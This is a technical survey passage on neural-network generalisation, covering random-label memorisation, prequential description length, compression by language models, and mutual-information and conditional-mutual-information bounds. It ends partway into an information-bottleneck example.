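Ordinary training can make a network memorise labels that have nothing to do with its inputs. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the training labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained standard image classifiers without changing the settings. A version of the Inception network with 1.65 million parameters learned the random labels of all 50,000 training images. It classified 9.8% of the test images correctly, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network classified all the training images and 85.8% of the test images correctly.

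The networks also fitted labels on images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels in 1,000 classes. Training took longer on random labels than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the training error stayed at zero while the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, reaching as much as 90%.

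### Why capacity cannot explain generalisation

A bound on the generalisation gap that depends only on the architecture, the training algorithm and the number of examples is the same for random labels as for true ones. The gap with random labels is 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least 90 points for the true labels too, although the actual gap there is 14 points.

This rules out several classical explanations of generalisation. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the best model in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1. It is close to its maximum of 1 for these networks, so the resulting bound is vacuous. Uniform stability measures the most that replacing one training example can change the trained model's loss. It depends only on the algorithm, so it is the same for true and random labels.

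Another explanation was that regularisation keeps the networks simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if training could reach only simple models, random labels would lead to a high training error. But Zhang and colleagues found that even with its regularisers on, the ImageNet network fitted about 90% of the random labels. With the true labels on CIFAR-10, turning off random cropping and weight decay lowered test accuracy only from 89% to 86%.

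*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that an informative bound must also use something such as margins, the size of the weights, compression or the bias of the training algorithm. The trained network's description length is a candidate because it can differ between networks trained on true labels and those trained on random labels.

### What it takes to memorise random labels

Random labels are almost certainly incompressible. Blier and Ollivier apply the usual counting argument to programs that compute the labels from the images. For 50,000 random labels on CIFAR-10, there is only a one-in-a-million chance that any such program is shorter than 166,075 bits. Any network that reproduces the random labels therefore needs a description about as long as the labels.

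The 166,000 bits amount to only a tenth of a bit for each of the Inception network's parameters, so it is not surprising that the network has room for the labels. However, they exceed the description length of about 144,000 bits at which the Occam bound becomes vacuous for 50,000 examples. The bound therefore correctly gives no guarantee for memorising networks, but it can still give a useful one for a network trained on true labels if that network has a much shorter description.

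Blier and Ollivier also trained a small network on MNIST with the variational method, which minimises the combined code length of the weights and labels. With true labels, the total was well below the code length of a uniform guess, and the weights accounted for about half of it. With random labels, the total was the same as for a uniform guess, and the weights carried no information. This result applies only to variational training, which did not fit the random labels. If a network has memorised random labels, its weights must contain nearly all of the labels' information.

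Networks that memorise random labels can also learn something useful about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on random labels and then fine-tuned them on new images. This pretraining sometimes helped with the new task and sometimes hurt, partly because the later layers had become too specialised.

### The first full accounting

Blier and Ollivier compared several codes for the training labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10, assuming the receiver already has the images. The table gives the code lengths in thousands of bits (kbits) and the test accuracy of the corresponding networks. The lengths marked "over" count only the weights, not the labels, so the full codes would be longer.

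| Code | MNIST | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Weights compressed for small devices | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Weights in a random subspace | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

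Sending the weights of an accurate network directly takes far more bits than sending the labels without a network. The variational code compresses the labels, but on CIFAR-10 the network with the shortest variational code is a poor classifier. Only the prequential code, which predicts each label with a network trained on the earlier ones, achieves both strong compression and high accuracy. It uses 0.9 bits per label on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.3 for a uniform guess.

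Retraining the network after every label would take too long, so Blier and Ollivier encoded the first few labels with a uniform guess and then retrained only once per block of labels. On CIFAR-10, their best network predicted better than the uniform guess after about 1,000 images, but took about 5,000 to make up for its bad early predictions. This delay is an example of the catch-up phenomenon.

The difference between the codes is surprising because, for regular models with d parameters, they should all add about (d/2) log₂ n bits to the code length under the true source. Neural networks don't satisfy this formula's assumptions. For the CIFAR-10 network whose weights take 428 million bits, which has about 13 million parameters, the formula gives about 104 million extra bits, more than 2,000 times the length of the whole prequential code.

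Blier and Ollivier do not settle why the variational code is so much longer. The optimisation may be imperfect, or independent normal distributions for the weights may approximate the true posterior poorly. The exact Bayesian code might also be long. They doubt that the prior is the cause, since several priors gave similar results.

### Shorter codes and what they leave out

Bornschein and colleagues later shortened the prequential codes to 31.9 kbits for CIFAR-10 and about 3.0 kbits for MNIST. For ImageNet, they obtained 2.8 million bits, a little over 2 bits per label, compared with 10 bits for a uniform guess. They mostly updated one network continuously, mixing new examples with earlier ones, instead of training in large blocks. They also adjusted the network's confidence as they went, because an overconfident network has a high log loss on its mistakes.

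Larger networks often had shorter codes, the opposite of what a penalty per parameter would predict. On CIFAR-100, making a network narrower hurt its predictions both at the start of the sequence, when there were few examples, and at the end.

These code lengths don't include the training program, architecture or random seed, which the receiver must already have. Blier and Ollivier's code for the CIFAR-10 labels is 45.3 kbits, or 5.7 kilobytes, so a training script of ordinary size could easily double the total. Years of research on these datasets have also shaped the architectures and training methods. By comparison, naming the best of 250 runs adds only 8 bits.

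The prequential results are good evidence that trained networks have short descriptions, given the images and the training program. Once the receiver has decoded all the labels, they can run the program on the full dataset and get the same final network. But these results can't explain why networks generalise. Each label adds the loss of a network that has not yet trained on that label, so the total code length is short because the networks generalise at every stage.

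### Language models as compressors

Counting the weights makes an even larger difference for language models. Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia with general-purpose compressors, with small transformers trained on the first tenth of the same text, and with the much larger Chinchilla. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Without the weights | With the weights |
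|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 (used by 7-Zip) | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Transformer, 200,000 parameters | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 14,008% |

The transformer with 3.2 million parameters beats both general-purpose programs even when the compressed size includes its weights. It is no use for compressing other kinds of data, and more than doubles the size of images and recorded speech. Chinchilla compresses speech to 21.0% of its original size, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC, but only if the compressed size excludes its 140 gigabytes of weights.

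*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that a model's size becomes negligible when it compresses enough data. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla saves 14.7% of the original size compared with LZMA2, so it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of similar text just to offset the size of its weights. Delétang and colleagues found that each dataset has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters take more bits than they save, and that this size grows with the dataset.

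*Information Capacity* (2025) compares language models by how well they compress text relative to the computation they need. Models of different sizes in the same series get similar scores, so the measure is useful for comparing one series with another. However, it doesn't include the model's description length.

If a language model sees each piece of training text once, the sum of its training losses is a prequential code length for that text, and the code doesn't need to include the model's weights. Decoding the text would mean repeating the whole training run, which takes too much computation to be practical, but the code length is easy to calculate from the training log.

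### Separating the model from the data

A prequential code length includes both what the network learned and what it still can't predict. One way to separate them is to subtract the code length that the final network would need for the same number of labels. On a plot of loss against the number of examples, the difference is the area between the curve and the final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses this area to estimate the final model's description length.

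*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same area as a simple estimate of epiplexity, a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. A photograph with shuffled pixels has high entropy but low epiplexity, because it contains plenty of randomness but almost nothing to learn. The paper also gives a more rigorous estimate, which adds up the KL divergences between a teacher model and a student model during training.

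The area can grow more slowly than the dataset. For example, if the loss after D examples is E + B/D^0.3, the area is about 0.43 B D^0.7, so a model trained on ten times as much data contains only five times as much information.

If the network sees its training data many times, it matters which final loss we subtract. The training loss gives the regret, with the trained network in place of the best-fitting member of the class. The test loss gives what Donoway and colleagues call the excess description length (EDL):

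EDL = L_preq − n L_test,

where L_preq is the prequential code length and L_test is the final network's average test loss. It follows that

regret = EDL + n × (generalisation gap).

Regret measures everything the network has learned about its training labels, including what it has merely memorised, while EDL measures only what helps with new data. For CIFAR-10, Bornschein and colleagues report a code length of 22,100 nats and a final test loss of 0.24 nats. These figures give an EDL of about 10,000 nats, or 15,000 bits, a little under half the total code length.

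Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is non-negative on average if no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data. Training for too long can violate this condition. They developed EDL to study fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, and illustrate EDL with several simple cases.

**Random labels.** If the labels are random and the model keeps predicting them uniformly, the prequential losses and the test loss all equal log₂ K for K classes, so the EDL is zero. Donoway and colleagues treat this as a general result, but it fails for a network that memorises the labels and becomes overconfident. Suppose a network has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten classes, and on each new image gives one class a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest equally among the other nine. Its test loss is 5.86 bits per label. If it predicted uniformly the first time it saw each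 training label, the prequential losses average 3.32 bits, and the EDL is 50,000 × (3.32 − 5.86), or about −127,000 bits. The regret is +166,000 bits, because the network now predicts its training labels perfectly.

Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to eight rules, each of which gives a different label to the first input. The first label takes 3 bits to encode and reveals which rule is correct. If that rule determines all other labels, the test loss falls to zero and the EDL is 3 bits, however many predictions the rule later improves. Donoway and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can work this way when the model already has the ability the task requires and training only has to identify it.

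A label's mutual information with the rule can't exceed the label's own entropy, so the claim that it can goes too far. Mutual information is an average, and a yes-or-no label gives at most one bit on average. A particular answer can give more. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", that answer takes 10 bits to encode and eliminates all the other rules. But the learner should expect it only once in 1,024 times, and the average information is about 0.01 bits.

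**Many separate facts.** Suppose a task involves K equally common facts. One example is enough to learn a fact, which then saves one bit on every later example of it. After n examples, the expected EDL is about

K [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)] bits.

With 100 facts, the total EDL is 0.5 bits after 10 examples, 53 bits after 179 and almost 100 bits after 1,000. The EDL per example rises at first, because learning more facts makes each new test example more likely to be familiar. It peaks at about 1.8 examples per fact, then falls as most examples repeat facts the learner already knows.

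Donoway and colleagues report from a companion study that real language models show a similar difference. The EDL per token at first rises with dataset size when fine-tuning teaches a new skill, but falls from the start when the model already has the skill. Teaching a model multiplication beforehand changed the first pattern into the second.

### Regret and the information in the weights

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, ask whether the regret can predict the generalisation gap. They first relate it to the information that the weights contain about the labels. Let X be the training images, Y their labels and θ the trained weights. The result requires that

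Q_θ(Y|X) ≥ T(Y|X, θ).

The left side is the probability that the trained network assigns to its training labels. The right side is the probability of those labels for someone who knows the images, the final weights, the training algorithm and the true source. Nobody can check the condition directly for a real network, but Yang and colleagues argue that it usually holds if the network fits its training data almost perfectly and many different sets of labels would lead to the same weights. It can fail if the network underfits, or if the labels can almost be inferred from the weights.

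The proof is short:

1. The regret is log₂ Q_θ(Y|X) − log₂ Q_preq(Y|X), where Q_preq is the distribution behind the prequential code. By the condition, this is at least log₂ T(Y|X, θ) − log₂ Q_preq(Y|X).
2. Let P(Y|X) be the true probability of the labels. Adding and subtracting its logarithm splits the expression into log₂ [T(Y|X, θ)/P(Y|X)] and log₂ [P(Y|X)/Q_preq(Y|X)].
3. The average of the first part is the mutual information between the weights and the labels, given the images. The average of the second is the KL divergence from the source to the prequential code.

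Therefore

E[regret] ≥ I(θ; Y|X) + E[D(P‖Q_preq)].

By the bits-back argument, the mutual information between the weights and the labels, given the images, is the net code length of the weights. The code uses the distribution of weights that training would produce for these images if the labels were redrawn from the source. If training is deterministic, the mutual information equals the entropy of the weights given the images.

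This code length can be much smaller than one would expect from the phrase "description length of the network". The mutual information is at most H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the labels once we know the images. If the images fully determine the labels, it is zero, however much the network has learned, because a code based on the true source already contains all the correct labels. The condition then requires the training loss to be zero. For photographs with clear labels, most of the regret must come from the KL divergence, which measures how long the network took to learn the source.

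### Does regret predict the gap?

Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10. They used every combination of three network depths, three strengths of weight decay and three batch sizes, with four random seeds on each of five subsets of 15,000 images. They calculated the prequential code in up to 40 blocks of increasing size, carrying the network over from one block to the next. The correlations include only networks with training accuracy above 85%.

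The regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap in both log loss and error rate. An estimate of the mutual information between the training data and the weights had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. The best competing measure, which also included information in the network's internal representations, had correlations of 0.84 and 0.72. Across 99 networks on CIFAR-100, the correlation between the regret and the gap was again at least 0.9. Three of these networks had a negative regret because they had barely fitted their training data.

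Some of this correlation is built in. Dividing the earlier identity by n gives

regret/n = gap + EDL/n.

Yang and colleagues' predictor therefore contains the quantity they want to predict. The regret uses no test images, but its prequential losses, like the test loss, are measured on images that the network had not yet trained on. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a network trained on about 88% of the images encodes the labels of the last 12%, and networks trained on at least two-fifths of the images encode the labels of the last half. These losses estimate the test loss of similar networks, and the regret and the generalisation gap are both calculated by subtracting the same training loss.

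Comparing regret with ordinary held-out loss would show whether regret adds anything. One could train on 88% of the images, measure the loss on the other 12%, and subtract the training loss. Yang and colleagues don't report this baseline, though it would need only one extra training run, compared with up to 40 stages for regret. The other measures in their comparison don't use held-out losses, so the lower correlations of those measures don't show that regret succeeds because it measures description length. The 540 networks also represent only 27 combinations of settings.

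### A bound that allows every error rate

Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on the test error from the regret. The Occam bound requires a code fixed before seeing any data, but a prequential description of the network depends on the training images. They therefore use the PAC-MDL bound of Blum and Langford, which applies to m + n labelled examples split at random into m for training and n for testing. The code may depend on all the images, but not on the split.

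Suppose a network makes a errors on the training set and b on the test set. The bound considers the probability that a random split would put at least b of these a + b errors in the test set:

Bucket(m, n, a, b) = Σ_{t=b}^{a+b} C(n, t) C(m, a+b−t) / C(m+n, a+b),

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n. It rules out b test errors if this probability is less than δ times the weight that the code gives to the network's description.

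The code for the weights depends on which images were in the training set, so the description must also name the split. There are C(m+n, n) possible splits, and the threshold becomes

(δ/2) × 2^(−2E[regret]/δ) / C(m+n, n).

We can test the bound on the worst possible result by setting b = n, so that the network gets every test example wrong. The sum then has only one nonzero term:

C(m, a)/C(m+n, a+n) = C(a+n, n)/C(m+n, n) ≥ 1/C(m+n, n).

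This is always above the threshold, because δ/2 is below 1 and the regret is non-negative by assumption. The bound therefore never rules out a test error of 100%, whatever the regret, training error or dataset size.

When 60,000 images are split into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, specifying which images are in the test set takes about 39,000 bits. If a network is wrong on exactly 10,000 of the 60,000 images, the chance that a random split makes those images the test set is about one in 2^39,000. The description of the split is therefore just long enough to account for this coincidence.

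Yang and colleagues' second bound, for randomised training, has the same problem. It limits the KL divergence between the training error rate and the error rate on all m + n examples. Even with a test error of 100%, this divergence is at most ln((m+n)/m), which is 0.18 nats in the example. Naming the split alone raises the bound to 0.54 nats, so the bound cannot rule out any test error.

Removing the penalty for the split would not be enough to make the bounds useful. Both proofs use the average regret over datasets, and moving from this average to a particular dataset multiplies it by 2/δ, which is 40 at 95% confidence. Even an average regret of 3,600 bits would become 144,000 bits, which is enough to make the square-root form of the Occam bound vacuous for 50,000 examples.

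## Information that weights hold about the training set

A network that has memorised random labels holds nearly all the information in those labels in its weights and does no better than guessing on new data. At the other extreme, weights that hold no information about the training set have the same expected loss on training examples as on new ones. Mutual-information bounds apply to the cases in between.

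### From mutual information to the gap

Let S be a training set of n independent examples and W the weights that training returns. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that

|E[R(W) − R̂(W)]| ≤ √(2σ² I(W;S) / n),

where R is the population loss, R̂ is the training loss and the information is in nats. The number σ limits how much the loss on one example fluctuates. For any fixed weights, the loss ℓ must satisfy ln E[exp(λ(ℓ − E[ℓ]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ. A normal variable with standard deviation σ satisfies this condition, and so does any loss between 0 and 1, with σ = ½.

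The proof uses the third step of the PAC-Bayes proof, which is known as the Donsker–Varadhan inequality:

E_P[f] ≤ D(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^f].

1. Let P be the joint distribution of S and W. Let Q be the distribution in which W comes from training on a different, independent dataset. Then D(P‖Q) is I(W;S) by definition.
2. Let f be λ(R(W) − R̂(W)). Its average under P is λ times the expected gap.
3. Under Q, the weights have nothing to do with S, so R̂(W) is an average of n independent losses whose mean is R(W). Therefore ln E_Q[e^f] is at most λ²σ²/2n.
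4. It follows that λ times the expected gap is at most I(W;S) + λ²σ²/2n. Dividing by λ and choosing the best positive λ gives the bound. Negative values of λ give the same limit in the other direction.

With 50,000 examples and 5,000 bits of mutual information, the expected gap in error rate is at most 0.19, the same limit that the Occam bound gives for a description of 5,000 bits. The agreement comes from an identity that Xu and Raginsky use. For any prior π over the weights, the KL term of a PAC-Bayes bound, averaged over training sets, is

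E_S[D(P_{W|S}‖π)] = I(W;S) + D(P_W‖π),

where P_{W|S} is the distribution of the weights for one training set and P_W is its average over all training sets. The last term is zero only if π = P_W, so P_W is the best prior in Catoni's result on PAC-Bayes bounds. To construct this prior, one would have to know the source and retrain the network on endless fresh datasets. Practical PAC-Bayes bounds use other priors, and on average their KL terms are larger.

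The mutual-information bound also guarantees less than PAC-Bayes, since it limits only the average gap over training sets. Xu and Raginsky's high-probability version divides the information by the allowed failure probability, so 5,000 bits count as 100,000 if the bound may fail 5% of the time. Some such penalty is unavoidable. An algorithm that memorises its data in 5% of runs and ignores it in the rest has about a twentieth of the mutual information of one that always memorises, but it still fails in 5% of runs. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) derives high-probability bounds from other measures of dependence, which can be more sensitive to rare events.

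Xu and Raginsky also turned their bound into a learning rule, which minimises the training loss R̂(w) plus 1/β times the information. Replacing the information with the KL divergence from a prior π gives the Gibbs algorithm, which draws weights with probability proportional to π(w) exp(−βR̂(w)). With log loss, this is a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power β/n. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap of the Gibbs algorithm is at most β/(2n). This bound shrinks as the dataset grows if β = √n, but stays at ½ if β = n, which corresponds to an untempered posterior.

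### A sample mean with infinite information

Suppose we estimate the mean of a normal distribution with variance v by the mean of n samples, and measure the squared error. The average loss is v(1 − 1/n) on the samples themselves and v(1 + 1/n) on new data, so the gap is 2v/n. The mutual information between the sample mean and the data is nevertheless infinite, because the data determine every decimal place of the mean. With 100 samples and v = 1, the mutual information is 8.7 bits if the mean is rounded to three decimal places. Rounding to six places instead raises it to 18.7 bits but has almost no effect on the loss.

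Adding normal noise of variance v/n to the sample mean can hide these digits, reducing the information to half a bit. The loss rises by v/n on both old and new data, so the gap is still 2v/n. Khribch and Alquier apply a similar idea to a gradient method with noise in each step. For certain exponential families with d parameters, they limit the information to d/2 nats with a suitable noise level and obtain an estimation error of order d/n.

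When training adds noise at every step, each step can add only a limited amount of information about the training set to the weights. If no gradient step is longer than a, and the noise in each weight has standard deviation b, that limit is a²/(2b²) nats. For b = 10a, 10,000 steps add at most 50 nats, which limits the gap between training and test error rates to 2.2 percentage points for 50,000 examples. But this is a lot of noise relative to the gradient steps. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, point out that with the noise levels people typically use in such methods, the bound does not shrink as the dataset grows.

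### One training example at a time

Bu and colleagues avoid the infinite information without adding noise. The gap is an average over training examples Zᵢ of the expected loss on a fresh example minus the loss on Zᵢ. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to each example separately gives

|E[R(W) − R̂(W)]| ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2σ² I(W;Zᵢ)).

This bound is never worse than the original, because for independent examples the terms I(W;Zᵢ) add up to at most I(W;S). For the sample mean, each term is ½ ln(n/(n − 1)), or about 1/(2n) nats, so the n terms add up to about half a nat. The information is infinite only when the mean is combined with n − 1 of the examples, which is enough to calculate the remaining one exactly.

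The squared loss does not satisfy the condition on σ for every possible estimate, so Bu and colleagues use a weaker condition for this example. The table compares their bound with the actual gap for v = 1.

| Samples | Actual gap | Single-sample bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.0014 |

The bound shrinks as 1/√n, while the gap shrinks as 1/n, because most of the fluctuation in the loss comes from the new data point and would be the same for any reasonable estimate. If μ is the true mean, the only part of the loss that depends on both W and Z is −2(W − μ)(Z − μ), whose variance is 4v²/n when W and Z are independent. Using this variance in place of σ² gives 2v/n for large n, which is the actual gap. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors*, prove more general bounds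 of this faster kind. Under their (η, c)-central condition, the rate depends on the mutual information instead of its square root.

### Recognising the training examples

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, measure how well someone could recognise the training examples, rather than how well they could reconstruct them. Their construction has four steps:

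1. Draw 2n examples from the source and arrange them in n pairs.
2. Toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. The other one is the "ghost".
3. Train on the n selected examples.
4. Show an observer all 2n examples and the trained weights. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the information that the weights give this observer about the coin tosses.

In symbols, CMI = I(W;U|Z̃), where U is the tosses and Z̃ is the 2n examples. Only the analysis uses the ghost examples, so applying the theorem doesn't require collecting them.

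The CMI is always finite because n coin tosses contain only n bits. An algorithm that outputs k of its training examples and nothing else has a CMI of k bits, however many decimal places those examples have. For losses between 0 and 1,

|E[R(W) − R̂(W)]| ≤ √(2 CMI / n),

with the CMI in nats. The proof is much like the earlier one. The expected gap is the average over pairs of the ghost's loss minus the training example's loss, and the coin tosses decide the sign of each difference. If the tosses were independent of the weights, each signed difference would average zero and lie between −1 and 1. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then applies with σ = 1.

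CMI solves the problem of infinite information for some simple learners. One such learner labels a number positive if it is at or above a cutoff, which training sets to the smallest positive example. If the inputs are continuous, the cutoff holds infinitely many bits about the data. But it depends on only one training example, and Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that the learner's CMI is at most ln(2n) nats. For 1,000 examples, this limit is about 11 bits, and the expected generalisation gap is at most 0.12.

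For the sample mean, however, CMI doesn't give a useful bound. With continuous data, the 2ⁿ possible training sets almost certainly have 2ⁿ different means, so an observer who knows the mean precisely enough can work out every coin toss. The CMI is then n bits, and the bound is 1.18 for a loss that cannot exceed 1. In *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021) note that deterministic training usually has the same problem, because each choice of training set is likely to produce different weights.

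### What predictions and losses reveal

Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore give the observer the network's predictions instead of its weights. This excludes information in weights that the network doesn't use. In the most practical version, the observer looks at one pair at a time and tries to tell from the two predictions which example was in the training set. The bound is then the average over pairs of √(2Iᵢ), where Iᵢ is the information that the predictions give about which example in pair i was used for training.

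For a classifier, Iᵢ involves only two predicted labels and one coin toss, so it can be estimated by repeating the tosses, retraining the network each time, and counting how often each combination occurs. In experiments by Harutyunyan and colleagues, the bound closely followed the actual gap. In one case, a network with 3 million parameters, trained deterministically on 4,000 examples, had a gap of 1%.

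*A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI* (Hellström and Durisi, 2022) gives the observer only the two losses. Losses are computed from predictions, and predictions from weights, so the information cannot increase at either step. The paper also derives bounds without the square root. If the network makes no training errors, its expected error rate on new data is at most the average information per pair, in bits.

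Suppose such a network has a 1% chance of misclassifying any example left out of training. If it classifies both examples in a pair correctly, the observer learns nothing, but an error reveals which example was left out. The information is therefore 0.01 bits per pair, and the bound gives exactly 1%. The square-root bound gives 11.8%. When the network makes some training errors, Hellström and Durisi use a third form of the bound, based on the KL divergence between two coins. In some of their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was tighter than the other forms.

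The observer can be given even less information. Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, describe a sequence of bounds in which the observer sees the predictions, then the losses, then only the difference between the two losses, and finally a binary version of the loss. The last bound gives the generalisation gap exactly.

Lu and colleagues also connect conditional mutual information (CMI) with ordinary mutual information by drawing n + m examples and leaving m of them out of training. With m = 1, there are only n + 1 possible training sets instead of 2ⁿ, but the bound can be looser. As m grows without limit, the bound approaches the one based on ordinary mutual information.

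But as these bounds get tighter, they explain less. The expected gap is the average loss on ghost examples minus the average loss on training examples, so the losses needed to estimate the information are enough to calculate the gap directly. The prequential regret had a similar problem, because it contained the gap it was meant to predict. A bound based on the weights could explain more, but it is usually vacuous for deterministic training.

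### Accurate learners that must reveal their data

For some simple problems, even the losses reveal almost everything about which examples were in the training set. Suppose each example z is a vector with D coordinates, each equal to 1/√D or −1/√D, and the weights w are a vector of length at most 1. The loss is −⟨w, z⟩ + ½‖w‖², where ⟨w, z⟩ is the inner product. The weights that minimise the training loss are the mean of the training vectors.

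Suppose fair coin tosses decide all the coordinates, with n = 100 and D = 10,000. Each training vector makes up a hundredth of the mean, so its inner product with the mean is about 0.01, while a ghost's is about zero. The random variation in both is only about 0.001, so an observer can identify the training vector in practically every pair. The CMI is therefore about 100 bits, its maximum. After adjusting for the range of the loss, the bound is 2.35, while the actual gap is 0.01.

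Measuring the information in the losses instead of the weights doesn't help. The losses in a pair differ by only about 0.01, but this is enough to identify the training vector. The information measures how reliably the losses distinguish training examples from ghosts, while the generalisation gap depends on how large the differences are.

One might hope that a cleverer learner could be just as accurate without revealing so much. Several theorems rule this out for certain convex problems, in which the loss is a convex function of the weights. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, compares what they prove:

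- Haghifam and colleagues (2023) studied gradient descent on one convex problem. It generalises, but CMI bounds based on its losses do not go to zero.
- Livni (2023) proved a lower bound on the ordinary mutual information between the weights and the training set, for every accurate learner on a problem with squared loss. This left open whether CMI could avoid the difficulty.
- Attias and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound on CMI for every learner that is accurate with high probability.

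For the linear loss −⟨w, z⟩, a learner needs about 1/ε² examples to get within ε of the best possible loss. Attias and colleagues showed that for some distribution, the learner's CMI is also at least of order 1/ε². The weights then contain a constant fraction of a bit per example, so the CMI bound stays roughly constant as the dataset grows, while the generalisation gap goes to zero. They also constructed an observer who can identify a fixed share of the training examples from the weights while rarely picking an example that wasn't used in training.

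These are worst-case results. The distribution can depend on the learner, and the number of dimensions in the CMI theorem must grow faster than the square of the number of examples. The theorems don't show that networks trained on photographs or text must reveal as much.

### Projecting and rounding the weights

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, argue that the failure is not inherent to CMI. They replace the trained weights with a compressed copy before measuring the information:

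1. Multiply the weights by a random matrix to reduce them to a few numbers.
2. Round these numbers or add noise to them.
3. Use the same matrix to map the result back to the original number of dimensions.

The bound is the sum of a conditional mutual information (CMI) term for the copy and a limit on how much the original's expected gap can exceed the copy's. On the linear problem of Attias and colleagues, where vectors and weights have length at most 1, a single number in the first step is enough to bound the expected gap by 8/√n for every learner, distribution and number of dimensions. For a wider class of problems that need not be convex, Sefidgaran and colleagues obtain a bound that shrinks as n^(−1/4).

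This answers the objection that CMI bounds cannot shrink at the right rate on such problems, but it does little to explain why the learner generalises. For the linear loss, the gap is the inner product of the weights with the difference between the training mean and the true mean. The weights have length at most 1, so the gap cannot exceed the length of that difference, which averages at most 1/√n. This argument gives a bound eight times tighter without measuring any information.

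Sefidgaran and colleagues also conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation. They prove that every learner for the linear problem has a compressed copy with nearly the same expected generalisation gap, and that anyone who identifies a fixed share of the copy's training examples must also wrongly identify many examples that were not used in training. This does not contradict the theorem of Attias and colleagues, because the copy's weight vector can be much longer than the problem allows. The result also guarantees only a similar gap, which doesn't by itself show that a learner can be accurate without memorising, since a learner that ignores its data has a gap of zero.

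### The trade-off for loss differences

The theorems about all accurate learners concerned information in the weights, so they left open whether every accurate learner must also reveal its training examples through its losses. In October 2026, Yueksel proved that this is true for a class of linear predictors that includes logistic regression with a squared penalty on the weights. The result requires only that the number of dimensions be at least a constant multiple of n, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the main theorem.

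Suppose a learner is within ε of the best expected loss on every distribution in a certain family, using about as few examples as possible. The observer sees the difference between the two losses in each pair, blurred by normal noise with standard deviation τ. Yueksel showed that for the worst distribution in the family, the information about the coin tosses is of the order of

n / (1 + (τ/ε)²) bits.

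Without noise, the loss differences therefore reveal a constant fraction of a bit per pair. In the example with 100 vectors, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would leave about half a bit per pair, and a standard deviation of 0.1 would leave about 0.007 bits. The theorem gives only orders of magnitude, because its upper and lower constants can differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

The result holds only if the learner must be accurate on the whole family of distributions. A learner that only has to be accurate on one distribution can always output the best weights for that distribution, and those weights contain no information about the training set.

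Standard bounds based on loss differences multiply the information term by the range of the loss. Yueksel's theorem implies that for every accurate learner in this class, some distribution keeps these bounds above a positive constant, although the gap is at most of order 1/√n. The bounds are too large because the loss differences are typically of size ε, far smaller than the range. Replacing the range with their root-mean-square size gives the right order, on average over the distributions used in the proof. But the root-mean-square difference is itself an upper bound on the gap, and it has the right order without the information term.

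## Compression inside a network's representations

Each hidden layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers, called the layer's representation. The information bottleneck is a theory about how much information about the input a representation should keep. A good representation of a handwritten digit, for example, might keep the shape and discard the thickness of the strokes. The theory's best-known claim is that networks learn to discard such details during training and generalise well as a result.

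### The bottleneck objective

Let X be the input, Y the label and T the representation. Since T depends on Y only through X, it cannot contain more information about Y than X does. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999 to choose the T that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The positive number β sets how many bits about the input it is worth keeping for each bit about the label.

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of morning sky, and rain follows them on 95%, 75%, 25% and 5% of days. X is the kind of sky and Y is whether it rains.

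| Representation | Bits about the sky, I(X;T) | Bits about rain, I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| All four skies | 2 | 0.451 |
| Two groups, rain likely or unlikely | 1 | 0.390 |
| One group | 0 | 0 |

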